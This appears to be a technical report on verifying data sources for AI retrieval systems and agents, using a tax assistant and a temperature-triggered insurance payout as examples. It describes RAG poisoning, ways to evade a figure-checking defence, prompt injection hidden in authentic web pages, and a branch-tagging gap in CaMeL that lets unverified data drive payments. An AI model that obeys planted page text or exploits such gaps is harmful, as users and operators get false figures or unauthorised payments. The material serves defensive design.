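A later version of Patil's paper contains evidence that its document comparison would miss a change from $15,000 to $15,500, which the first version gave as an example of what the comparison catches. The comparison used embeddings, and the original and altered passages have a cosine similarity of 0.9997, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. Across 100 altered pairs from real IRS text, the average similarity was 0.9996 and the lowest was 0.9974.

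The first version flagged a new document as a possible contradiction if its similarity to an authoritative one was between 0.55 and 0.92. At 0.9997, the forged passage would have counted as a near copy, with the authoritative passage as support for it. Both versions used the same embedding model, so the figures are comparable. The similarity is high because an embedding mostly represents a passage's topic, and the forged passage is still about the standard deduction.

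The later version compares the numbers themselves. A program extracts each figure together with what it refers to, such as the standard deduction for a single filer in dollars, and looks up what other passages give for the same item. If three sources give $15,000 and a new document gives $15,500, the system blocks the new figure because no other source supports it. Patil took 2,742 passages from five IRS publications and made 430 altered versions. Most raised an amount by $1 to $1,000, and the rest cut one by about 3% to imitate an earlier year. The check caught all 430, while a comparison of embeddings missed 351.

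All of those attacks changed a figure that appears in at least two passages. Only 86 of the 199 distinct figures in the collection appear in two or more, so the other 113 had nothing to be compared with. The extraction program is also easy to evade. Three of the seven ways Patil tried worked every time: writing the amount in words, writing "$15.5K", and giving it as a percentage of the previous year's amount.

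An honest correction can also look like an attack. When Congress raised the 2025 deduction to $15,750 in July 2025, the first correct document would have contradicted every other source in the store. Patil's system also flags changes outside an agency's usual season for announcements, which for the IRS is October and November, so it would have flagged the July change too. Patil's test data also treat a correct value as an attack. One of eight "poisoned" values given to a small language model was a gift tax exclusion of $19,000, with $18,000 as the right answer. But $19,000 is the correct figure for 2025, and the same test uses the 2025 deduction of $15,000.

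Patil measured false alarms on 100 Wikipedia passages that contained no government figures, so the check had nothing to flag. We therefore don't know how often it would block a genuine update. Until somebody measures that, it is safer to respond to a flagged number by fetching the original again than by automatically restoring the old figure.

### Pages that change after indexing

A page can also change between the day someone checks it and the day a program downloads it. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed two ways an attacker could cheaply exploit this in training data. The first targets public image collections that list web addresses instead of storing the pictures. Some of those addresses were on expired domains, and according to Kapelinski and Kreutz, an attacker could have taken control of 0.01% of each of two collections by registering domains for $60. The second is to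 edit a Wikipedia page just before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot preserves the edit even if volunteers reverse it minutes later. The NSA reports that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia was vulnerable to this.

A document store runs the same risk whenever it refreshes its pages. Suppose the store includes an accountant's blog whose domain has lapsed. The new owner can get a valid certificate for the domain, so the HTTPS check in step 1 passes. The page's hash will have changed, though, and the NSA advises discarding any download that does not match its recorded hash.

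That rule suits a photograph, which has no reason to change, but not a tax page, which is meant to be updated. The IRS later added a notice that its page with the $15,000 figure is historical, and that alone changed the page's hash. For pages like this, the pipeline should treat a mismatch as a new document, repeat the first step, and check whether the domain has changed hands. It should also keep the old version with its dates so that people can still check receipts that refer to it.

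The NSA suggests that sites such as Wikipedia guard against last-minute edits by taking snapshots in random order or holding edits for review before a snapshot. A document store can do something similar by fetching a page twice, a few days apart, and indexing only the text that appears both times. The delay does little harm to a guide to tax law, but it would make an airport temperature reading useless.

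### Removing everything a source supplied

An operator who learns that a source has been compromised can use the signed records to find everything that came from it. RAGtrap, built by Kapelinski and Kreutz, maps each source to its chunks and each chunk's hash to its record. When a source is revoked, RAGtrap deletes all of its chunks and refuses later ones. In a test on 206 documents, each containing clean chunks and three planted ones, revoking the attacker's source removed all 618 planted chunks and none of the 672 clean ones. Deleting every affected document would have removed all 1,290 chunks.

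The separation was perfect partly because the researchers gave all the planted passages a single attacker identity. In RAGtrap's sample record, the source is a domain name. An attacker who posts on a shared site has the same domain as its honest users, and revoking Wikipedia because of one editor would remove far more than the poisoned passages. Stores that draw on shared sites also need to record the author or account.

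RAGtrap can also trace a suspicious passage to its source, but only if the investigator has the exact text. With unaltered text, it traced 99% of the planted passages. It missed five because the same text had also arrived from another source, in which case it returns no answer. When the researchers rewrote each passage with a probability of 30%, it traced 69%, and at 50% it traced half. An operator can avoid most of these failures by logging the identifier of every retrieved chunk, so that an investigator can look up the stored text instead of copying it from an old answer.

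Revocation also has to cover the embeddings and any cached copies. It is hard to reconcile with the append-only database that the NSA recommends, although the NSA accepts that operators may need to delete old material. One way to satisfy both aims is to delete the chunk from the index but keep its record, with a signed note of who removed it and why. None of this detects poisoning, so somebody still has to discover that the source was bad.

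### Checking the embeddings and the search

An attacker can suppress a passage without changing its text. If someone alters the embedding of the chunk that gives the $16,100 deduction, searches for the deduction may never return that chunk, and the check at retrieval will not detect the omission, because it examines only returned chunks.

*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) surveyed seven vector databases and search tools and found that none checks stored embeddings by default. Wanger, who works for a security company, was mainly concerned with insiders who hide stolen data inside embeddings, but the proposed defence, VectorPin, also applies here. It puts one signature over the hash of the text, the hash of the embedding and the name of the model that produced it. A checker can then tell an altered embedding from altered text or a change of model. Wanger also recommends a regular job, nightly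 or hourly, that checks every stored embedding, and this job would find the suppressed tax passage.

VectorPin does not help if the attacker has the signing key, or changed the text before the model turned it into an embedding. An attacker can also move a signature, along with its text and embedding, to a different record undetected unless the operator includes the record's identifier in the signed fields. Compression may cause false alarms, because some stores save memory by keeping only an approximation of each embedding, and a hash of the original numbers will not match it. To avoid this, the operator would have to keep the originals too.

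Even if every chunk and embedding is intact, a company that runs the store for someone else could skip the search or run one that takes less computation. *VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let the provider prove that it ran the retrieval correctly without revealing its documents. Proving a comparison with every document would take a great deal of computation, so VeriRAG supports approximate search, which examines only the most promising part of the index. It also avoids proving that the provider sorted the results, which in principle is unnecessary because five results are the best five if no other candidate scores higher than the lowest of them. Table lookups for vectors and merging chunks reduce the work further. The system handled a 37-gigabyte dataset, though a proof took a minute and a half.

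Such a proof shows only that the search was run correctly. If a planted passage matches the question best, the search will return it and the proof will still be valid. Approximate search can also miss the best passage without anyone cheating. For an operator that runs its own store, a Merkle root and regular checks are probably enough. The proof is worth using only when the provider has a reason not to run the search properly.

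### What a receipt leaves out

The operator produces the receipt in step 6 and could write a false one when answering. Storing a Merkle root of the receipts outside the operator's control prevents later changes, but it doesn't prevent a false entry at the start. It helps if another party signs too.

In Guan's AEX, the model's provider can be the signer. The client's request is put into a fixed format and hashed, the answer is hashed separately, and the provider signs the two hashes together. If the answer arrives in pieces, each piece's hash is added to a running hash that begins with the request, so dropping, adding or reordering a piece changes the final value. A trusted relay that rewrites a request or an answer can sign a receipt for the change, which distinguishes permitted edits from tampering.

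For the tax assistant, the protection depends on who retrieves the passage. If the operator's own pipeline fetches it, the passage is part of the request to the model, and a signature over the full request covers it. But the client may choose to cover only some fields, and a receipt that omits the messages does not cover the passage. If the provider searches the web itself, the passage never appears in the client's request. Guan says that AEX cannot rule out hidden retrieval or hidden prompts, and that it does not prove which model weights produced the answer.

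TRACE, a newer specification, covers the agent's surroundings. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, then transferred its governance to the Linux Foundation in August (Linux Foundation, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine (2026) compares the result to a tamper-resistant receipt and quotes OPAQUE's chief executive as saying that it can "prove what [AI agents] actually did".

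The sample record in PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026) supports a narrower claim. It lists the model, the processor platform, a hash of the policy in force and the class of data involved. For the agent's tool calls, it has only one hash and a count of three calls. An auditor can use that hash to confirm that a transcript is the original, but only if somebody has kept the transcript. The sample has no field for where a tool's data came from or whether anyone checked it. If an insurer's agent had read 40.1 °C from a dishonest relay, a record of this kind would presumably still be valid, and the hashed transcript would include the relay's number. TRACE also depends on the processor attestation that researchers have broken on some machines, and the key in the sample record uses P-256, one of the curves that Valsorda distrusts.

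Neither design links a statement in an answer to the passage behind it, so a genuine citation and a genuine log may belong to different answers. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, therefore bind together the exact words of the claim, the exact span of the source, the version of that source, and the steps the agent had taken up to that point. They swapped parts between receipts in 1,280 trials, and their checker caught 1,275 of the swaps. When the citation and the log were simply stored side by side, a checker caught only 18% of the cases in which a claim had moved to the wrong receipt.

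Hu and colleagues' checker confirms that the cited span exists and is unchanged, but not that it supports the claim. They tested it on 16 claims that shared words with their source but were not supported by it, and all 16 passed. An assistant that answered $15,500 and cited the genuine $15,000 passage could therefore hold a valid receipt. A second check, which looks for conflicts between claim and source, still accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims in a test on 384 pairs. Hu and colleagues also assume that the program that logs the tool results is honest, since the receipt commits to whatever that program recorded.

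## Deciding what the AI may do with verified and unverified data

If a tax assistant checks where every page came from but only stores the results, its answers won't change. It needs a rule for each of four results: the proof is valid, the proof is invalid, the data came with no proof, or the check never finished. Software often groups the last three as "unverified", which loses information. An invalid signature suggests tampering or a fault, while a missing one is normal because so few publishers sign their data.

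### Four rules on the two examples

An operator can refuse unverified data, rank it lower, label it for the model, or let it inform an answer but not trigger an action.

| Rule | The tax passage | The airport temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The assistant answers only from pages that pass. If passing requires a signature, it loses the IRS page on the 2026 deduction. | The program ignores an unsigned reading and may miss a real heatwave. |
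| Rank lower | A signed statute comes ahead of a blog, but the blog still comes first on topics no signed page covers. | The rule has no effect, because the program reads one number and has nothing to rank. |
| Label | The model sees "irs.gov, fetched over HTTPS on October 23, 2024" beside the passage, and may ignore it. | A label means nothing to a program that compares a number with 40, though it helps a person who handles claims. |
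| Inform but not act | The assistant can quote the figure with its source but cannot enter it in a tax return. | The reading can open a claim, but the payment waits for a verified one. |

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a version of the last rule for AI agents. The agent may always make calls that have no consequences, but every other call has to satisfy a policy based on labels attached to the data it depends on. The operator has to decide carefully which calls have no consequences, because even a web search can leak private data in its search terms. An answer can also do harm without any call, since a person who reads $15,500 on the screen may type it into a tax return.

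Patil's RAGShield requires more trusted sources for higher-stakes questions. A source must have a trust value of at least 0.8 for legal and medical questions, 0.6 for financial ones and 0.3 for procedural ones. The pipeline caps a document's trust value according to how it checked the document: 0.5 if it only confirmed the web address over TLS, 0.6 if it also recorded a hash on arrival, 0.8 if it compared the document with several official sources, and 1.0 for a full signature.

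With these numbers, the assistant could not use a genuine IRS page to answer a financial question if HTTPS were the only check. Recording a hash would raise the page to exactly 0.6, enough to pass, even though a hash made on arrival adds no evidence about who wrote the page. The page would fail again if the software classed the question as legal. Patil has designed these graded levels but not built them. An operator should test any such thresholds on common questions before adopting them.

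### When the verifier is down

When the verifier does not respond, a system that fails open carries on as if the check had passed, while one that fails closed refuses to proceed until the verifier is back. Failing open lets an attacker bypass the check by causing an outage, and flooding a server with traffic is usually much easier than forging a signature.

While the verifier is down, the tax assistant can keep answering from passages it verified earlier, showing the date of the last successful check, and accept no new pages. Its figures may then go out of date. An outage in July 2025 would have left it giving the deduction as $15,000 after Congress had raised it.

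The insurance program should fail closed, but the insurer then keeps the money for as long as the check is down. If the insurer also runs the verifier, it gains from every outage. To limit this, the contract can require the program to store and time-stamp the signed reading at once, check it later, and pay as of the original date. After a fixed delay, say 48 hours, the claim could go to a person whom neither side employs.

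A system that refuses an action can also suggest a next step. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), a trusted program outside the model carries out each action only if it has a fresh, unused approval for that exact request. Otherwise it refuses and returns one of a fixed set of replies, such as a suggestion to save a draft and ask for approval. When a payment is blocked, the insurer's system could prepare a claim that needs one signature.

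Ma and Schmid tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant text to redirect agents doing ordinary work such as banking and travel booking. With the older model GPT-4o-mini, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 31.5% to 0.6%, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%.

### What a strict rule leaves out

Because so few publishers sign their content, a rule that accepts only signed sources would leave mostly governments, large news organisations and companies with staff to manage keys. It would exclude a local accountant who correctly explained the July 2025 change but still accept a signed page from 2024 with the old figure.

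Language models may already favour big publishers, and a ranking rule that does the same would add to that tendency. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that all 13 models they tested tended to side with newspapers of larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. They also warn that outside interests can capture institutions, and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account.

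Strict lists of approved actions also block legitimate ones. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports an AgentDojo banking test in which such a list cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. The two current models resisted every attack without the list, so it brought no measured gain, although it did stop seven calls that served the attacker. The test covered only 20 task-attack pairs per condition, and the list might have helped more against harder attacks.

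### Whether models heed labels

Labelling data lets a system keep using useful sources, but it works only if the model takes the label into account. Schuster and colleagues gave open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's date of birth, and attributed each table to an invented source. Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts.

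When the researchers showed the social media table twice, every model switched to preferring it. The average preference moved by about 30 points when both copies came from the same account and 34 when they came from two, but by only 6 when a single copy named both accounts. The models were responding mostly to repeated text, not to the number of sources. Telling them to weigh credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Several copies of a forged $15,500 passage in a document store could therefore outweigh one passage labelled as the IRS's, so the pipeline should remove duplicates before the model sees them.

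*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 written scenarios. The models answered without reasoning step by step, and newer ones have since appeared. In one test, two sources contradicted each other. One had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers swapped the two records and measured how much the models' choices changed as a result.

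| Model | Named the more reliable source | Shift in choice when the records were swapped (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

All six models could identify the more reliable source, but for some, reliability hardly affected the decision. GPT-5.4 was influenced much more by whether two reports came from separate observations, which moved its choice by 70 points. When the prompt included a trusted record that settled the conflict, all six answered correctly at least 96% of the time. This suggests that a pipeline should resolve conflicts itself where it can and give the model the result instead of a reliability score.

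The wording of the prompt also matters. For two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, restating the sources' records raised the shift from 1.0 to 25.6 points in one and from 4.6 to 13.6 points in the other. Adding an explicit rule for weighing the evidence raised it to about 65 points in both. Neither change had much effect on a smaller Qwen model.

Warnings about bad sources have a similar weakness. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" to four-choice questions. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, its hint should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by

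log(3r / (1 − r)).

A hint from a source with 25% accuracy, which is pure chance, should not change a model's log-odds for the hinted answer, and a hint from a less accurate source should lower them. Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B still moved towards the hint when the prompt put the source's accuracy at 25%, and even at 0%. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the log-odds by about 0.44, which multiplies the odds by roughly 1.5. When the hint appeared in a retrieved passage, an explicit warning weakened its effect but did not remove it. Both models are very small, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether large ones behave the same way.

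A favourable label on a wrong answer can do more damage than no label. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma followed a wrong suggestion in 1.3% of cases when the prompt called its source 20% reliable, and in 58.6% when it called the source 90% reliable. Claude's rates were 2.6% and 20.3%. The pipeline must therefore add labels outside the retrieved text, because otherwise an attacker can write "verified by the IRS" into a planted passage.

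An operator can test a model by keeping the passages the same and swapping their labels. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends including both true and false updates, so that the tester can tell whether the model changed its answer for good reason or has become easier to persuade.

### Citing a source and being influenced by it

Suppose the assistant answers "$15,500" and cites a signed IRS page, but took the number from an unsigned blog it also retrieved. A rule that checks only the cited sources would approve the answer. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) treats as separate questions whether the answer is right, whether the citations match the expected evidence, and whether removing a passage changes the output.

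ProvenAI measures each retrieved passage's influence by removing that passage alone and generating the answer again. The score gives 80% of its weight to changes in the answer's words and 20% to changes in its citations. In the worked example, the model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality and cited the two expected passages. One of those two had little influence, while seven of the eight uncited passages counted as influential.

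The distinction is sound, but this example is weak evidence of the gap's size. Faizan and Alharthi checked citations on 7,405 questions without the influence test, which takes about eleven generations per question. The average influence score in the example was 0.97 out of 1, so removing almost any passage changed nearly all of the answer's wording. A model with only three billion parameters might reword its answer that much and still reach the same conclusion.

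The tax assistant needs only a narrower version of the test. It can generate the answer again without the unverified passages and compare the dollar amounts. If they differ, an unverified source probably affected the number, regardless of which sources the answer cites.

### Authentic pages that mislead or give orders

In early 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website, ranking himself first in an invented South Dakota contest. According to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim as fact within 24 hours. Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it as fact. Other chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke, until Germain added "this is not satire" to the page.

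Nobody doubted where the article came from. A signature, a TLS transcript proof and a Merkle root would all have confirmed that Germain's site published exactly those words. A useful rule would have depended on whether the source was a good authority on the claim, and people are poor authorities on their own rankings. A rival reporter later tried to take first place with another article and failed. Germain says this was because the BBC and several blogs had by then repeated the original claim, even though the BBC article called it false. That fits the repetition effect that Schuster and colleagues measured.

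An authentic page can also contain instructions aimed at the model. The model receives the page in the same block of text as the user's request, so it may obey text it was only supposed to read. This attack is known as prompt injection. A signature doesn't prevent it, because the signature covers every byte of the page, including a hidden line that tells AI assistants to recommend a particular accountant. Genuine sites also carry reviews, comments and advertisements written by other people.

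Refusing a source does not help when the same document contains both the facts the AI needs and planted instructions. The AgentDyn benchmark includes such cases, and *Environment Steering* (2026) handles them with rules about content, because no trustworthy source is available. Marking outside text as untrusted is an unreliable defence. In the *aiAuthZ* test, a standard marking method raised successful attacks on one model from 0 in 20 to 2 in 20, though that sample is too small to give a rate.

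The temperature is easier to protect because the program can accept one number within a plausible range and discard the rest of the page. An attacker can then use planted text to change the number, but not to give the AI other instructions. For this contract, though, the attacker only needs to change 39.6 to 40.1.

### Limits enforced in code

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, limits what planted text can do, on the assumption that some will reach a model. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted pages and returns values but cannot use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks a policy before each tool call.

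For the insurer, the privileged model might write this:

```
page = fetch_weather("KPHX")
temp = ask_quarantined("latest air temperature in °C", page, number)
if temp >= 40:
    send_money(policy.holder, policy.amount)
```

An order on the weather page to pay someone else can affect only `temp`, because the recipient and the amount come from the policy. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example rule that forbids a payment if its recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. This program would satisfy that rule even with a forged temperature, since the temperature decides only whether the payment happens. The insurer therefore also needs a rule that the temperature in the condition must come from a signed reading.

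Enforcing that rule is harder than it looks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, show that CaMeL tags a variable changed inside a branch only if the program actually takes that branch. Their example leaks a secret bank balance, but the same gap should let an unverified temperature through:

```
pay = True
if temp < 40:
    pay = False
if pay:
    send_money(policy.holder, policy.amount)
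```

If the temperature reading is forged as 41, the program skips the second assignment. `pay` then keeps its trusted tag, and the payment goes out even though it depended on the forged reading.

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces usefulness. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the original results showed CaMeL stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. In Garby and colleagues' reruns on the banking tasks, CaMeL blocked every attack with its policy checks on, but completed only about half as many tasks as with them off. Banking is one of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, so the loss may differ in the others.

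With the checks off, two attacks succeeded through a task that told the agent to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that could call any tool the file named, which defeated the separation between the two models.

Other designs try to preserve more of the agent's usefulness. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which hides a tool's result from the planning model only when showing it would lower the trust level of the conversation. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before it runs, so an agent can repair a forbidden step before using any resources on it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write its actions in the programming language Scala, whose compiler rejects code that uses a permission it was not given.

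Garby and colleagues' own agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its checks, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. It does this partly by letting a plan include an explicit step, visible to an auditor, that accepts a piece of untrusted data. Both successful attacks went through such a step.

Tracking data sources is not enough to make some tasks safe. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the agent has to take the recipient and amount from that file. An attacker who replaces the file gets the payment even though the agent followed the user's request, and a rule strict enough to prevent this also blocks every legitimate bill. For a new payee, the operator can ask a person to confirm the account, ideally against details that did not arrive with the bill.

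## When a single provider is the only source

A program that pays only on signed temperatures rejects readings altered by any relay, cache or intruder between the weather service and the insurer, but it still accepts whatever the weather service signs. This matters most with a centralised provider, a single organisation that produces or controls the data, with no independent second source in use. For the standard deduction that organisation is the IRS, and for the Phoenix policy it is whoever runs the airport's weather station.

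When Coinbase introduced its signed prices, it warned that using them "requires trusting the publisher to post correct prices and keep the signing key safe". Rekt's *Coinbase & The Oracle* quotes this warning and complains that Coinbase then merely assured readers that it deserved the trust.

### Where the proof stops

A valid signature on a reading supports only the claim that the holder of the key signed "40.1 °C at KPHX at 22:51". Similarly, a TLS transcript proof supports the claim that the server with a given certificate sent certain bytes while a witness was present. In both cases, a reader has to trust the provider's readings to conclude that it was 40.1 °C at the airport.

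Suppose hosts and relays falsify one reading in a hundred, and the weather service itself gets one in a thousand wrong. Without checks, about 1.1% of readings are false. Perfect checks on the hosts and relays bring that down to 0.1%. Longer keys, more notaries or a Merkle tree over the archive can't reduce it further, because the remaining errors happen before anyone signs the data.

In the 1920s, Americans bet on the hourly temperatures that newspapers printed from government reports, and some gamblers tried to corrupt the figures both at the source and in transit. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather* (2026), gamblers in St. Louis and other cities offered weather officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify the record, and some in St. Louis altered the figures while messenger boys were carrying them to the newspapers. The Weather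 Bureau asked newspapers to refuse any report with erasures on it. A digital signature would detect alterations far more reliably than that rule, but it would not stop a bribed official from signing a false figure, just as the signature check in Patil's tests did not stop insiders with valid keys.

The table lists what a provider, or someone inside or upstream of it, can do while every check passes.

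| What goes wrong | The airport temperature | The tax deduction | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False value | An employee replaces a measured 39.6 °C with 40.1 | Someone with publishing rights posts $16,500 for $16,100 | The instrument's own log; the formula in the law |
| Wrong measurement | A faulty or heated thermometer shows 40.1 °C | A clerk applies the inflation formula to the wrong months | Other thermometers nearby; anyone who redoes the sum |
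| Revised history | The service signs 39.6 °C for an hour it had already signed as 40.1 | The agency changes a page and keeps its old date | A saved copy of the first version |
| Omission | The day's list lacks the hottest hour | The page leaves out the extra amount for people over 65 | Numbered readings with a gap; the instructions for the tax form |
| Equivocation | The policyholder gets 40.1 °C and the insurer 39.6 | AI crawlers get one page and browsers another | Two recipients who compare |
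| Delay | The reading comes out ten minutes late, after an employee has bet on it | The new figure reaches some advisers before the public | A clock that the provider does not control |
| No service | The feed stops during the heatwave | The site goes down in filing season | Nothing has to, since everyone notices |

If the provider signs its data, sending different values to different users or later revising a value leaves two conflicting signed messages as evidence. A false value sent consistently leaves only one message, with a valid signature. Revisions are the hardest of these to judge, because honest weather services also correct their records after quality control. A contract therefore has to specify whether the first published value or the corrected one counts.

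A provider can also stop for reasons unrelated to the data. In mid-May 2026, about 400,000 home weather stations in France lost their signal. franceinfo's *Un matin, plus rien !* (2026) traces this to a commercial dispute between the brand, La Crosse Technology, and eMessage, which broadcast the weather information to the stations. An insurance program that relied on such a feed and refused payment until data arrived would have stopped paying that same morning.

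### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

Météo-France, the French national weather service, runs an automatic station at Charles de Gaulle airport that pilots and air traffic controllers depend on. Until April 2026, Polymarket also used it to settle daily bets on the highest temperature in Paris.

On April 15 the temperature there peaked at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall. In the evening it rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes while the humidity dropped sharply, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. The half-hourly readings were 16 °C at 21:00, 22 °C at 21:30 and 16 °C at 22:00. Antena 3's *Anchetă în Franța*, a Romanian summary of a New York Times report, lists them as 16.1, 22.2 and 16.1 °C, which look like the same whole-degree readings converted to Fahrenheit and back.

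A similar jump had occurred on April 6, from about 18 to 21 °C at around 19:00. Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) reports that the temperature fell back after five minutes, while Antena 3 describes a slow decline over the following hour. Each jump set that day's maximum temperature, which decided the bets.

Some people had bet on this outcome. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one account staked $119 on April 15, 20 times its usual amount, and made $21,398, so the market price implied about a half-percent chance of winning. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* reports that on April 6 another account, less than a month old, turned $735 into nearly $14,000. Bets for the two days totaled about $1.4 million, and each day's total was more than twice the usual amount.

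The people who noticed the jumps were outside the chain that carried the data from the station to the payout. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who used to work at Météo-France, runs a company that certifies weather data for parametric insurance. This type of insurance, which includes the Phoenix policy, pays when a measurement crosses a threshold, without proof of loss. He had set up phone alerts for extreme changes and received one on April 6. Members of Infoclimat, a volunteer weather association, reported both jumps to Météo-France, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*.

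Digi24's *Pariuri suspecte câștigate pe starea vremii* reports early suspicions of sensor drift or a maintenance problem. Commentators on the association's forum focused on the bets only after the second jump. Hallali told DL News that no neighbouring station had recorded the jump, and the analytics firm Bubblemaps also found no trace of it elsewhere in the area.

Météo-France's technicians examined the data and inspected the station. The service then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system, citing physical findings on one of its instruments. The station stood beside a public road behind a one-metre fence, and Clubic reports that no camera covered it. The door of the sensor's shelter now has a padlock.

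On April 19, Polymarket moved its Paris bets to the station at Le Bourget, another airport near the city. Clubic cites the analyst Aakash Gupta's objection that this replaces one exposed thermometer with another under the same standard of protection. The objection seems fair. The bets no longer depend on an instrument that someone may know how to reach, but there is still no second source to check the new one against.

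According to ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator, the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened the investigation on May 4. The unit gave the case to the national police office for cybercrime. In July the regulator ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket for promoting illegal gambling, and mentioned the weather bets among its concerns. Polymarket (2026) said on July 22 that it was in dialogue with the cybercrime unit, and in August it filed a legal challenge to the block. No arrest has become public, and the hair dryer and cigarette lighter in the news stories are guesses by traders and weather enthusiasts. Tampering is strongly suspected and is the subject of a formal complaint, but no court has established it.

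If the suspicion is right, the thermometer may have worked correctly, because the air around it really was at 21.9 °C. Restricting physical access to the thermometer would have done more good than having Météo-France sign the reading, even with the strongest post-quantum algorithm available.

### Compound and the price of DAI

In the Compound case, the provider told the truth. Compound is a lending program on a blockchain. Borrowers deposit collateral worth more than their loan. If prices move so that the collateral no longer exceeds the loan by the required margin, anyone may repay part of the loan and take some of the collateral at a discount. This is called liquidation, and it depends entirely on the prices the program uses.

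Compound took its prices from Coinbase, which signed them. Test code for the system, published as Observable's *compound uniswap view tests*, fetches a batch of Coinbase's price messages from a web address and posts them to the price program with their signatures. Because of the signatures, anybody could deliver the prices without having to be trusted.

DAI is a cryptocurrency meant to be worth one dollar. On November 26, 2020, its price on Coinbase rose briefly from $1 to $1.30, according to ForkLog's *DAI price spike on Coinbase triggers $100m liquidations on Compound*. Suppose loans may not exceed 75% of collateral, and a borrower had deposited $100,000 in another dollar coin and borrowed 70,000 DAI. If the DAI price rises from $1.00 to $1.08, the debt rises from $70,000 to $75,600, and the loan can be liquidated although the borrower has done nothing. If the price used is $1.20 and liquidators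 get an 8% bonus, one who repays 10,000 DAI receives $12,960 of collateral for coins that were worth $10,000 an hour earlier.

The Block's *DAI price increase led to a massive $88 million worth of liquidations* (2020) reports, based on blockchain data, that $88.4 million of collateral was liquidated on Compound. CryptoSlate's *Seeming oracle attack causes $100m in Ethereum DeFi liquidations* cites a figure of about $100 million from the tracking site LoanScan. Both figures overstate the borrowers' loss, since liquidation also cancels debt. LoanScan's figure for dYdX, another lender, was $7 million, and MakerDAO, the system that issues DAI, had almost no liquidations. This is consistent with Compound's price source being the cause of the gap, though the lenders also differed in size and in what their customers had borrowed.

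CryptoSlate leaves open whether somebody pushed the price up or it rose through ordinary trading. Either way, Coinbase's message was accurate, because DAI did trade at $1.30 on Coinbase. But the program used the price on that one exchange as DAI's price across the whole market.

Compound's price program also compared each signed price with a recent average from Uniswap, an exchange that runs on the blockchain, and refused any price more than 20% away from that average. If the average was $1.00, the program would still accept $1.20, which is more than enough to liquidate the borrower in the example.

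Afterwards Compound's users voted on a proposal to compensate those affected with tokens worth 8% of their liquidated value. According to Decentralise's *Compound's Reimbursement Proposal Fails*, it failed by a wide margin. The general view was that the system had worked as designed, and although the design itself was the problem, borrowers had not been promised a different one.

### Remedies, tried on the Paris readings

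A rule could hold back any reading that differs by more than 3 °C from the median of the three nearest stations. It would have held back the April 15 reading, which was about 5 °C too high, and probably the April 6 one, by a small margin. The rule works without knowing how a sensor was heated, but it needs readings from separate instruments. A second website that repeats the Charles de Gaulle reading would have shown the same error. Météo-France also runs the station at Le Bourget, some 10 km away. Heating one thermometer would not affect the other, but an intruder in Météo-France's central computers could change both readings.

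Comparing nearby stations works much less well near a payout threshold. Two untampered stations a few kilometres apart can easily differ by half a degree, so neighbouring readings cannot settle whether Phoenix reached 39.6 or 40.1 °C. A better approach there is to make the payout change less with each half degree. If the policy pays nothing at 39 °C, the full amount at 41 °C and a proportional share in between, pushing the reading from 39.6 to 40.1 °C raises the payout from 30% to 55%. With a single threshold between those readings, the same change would raise it from zero to the full amount.

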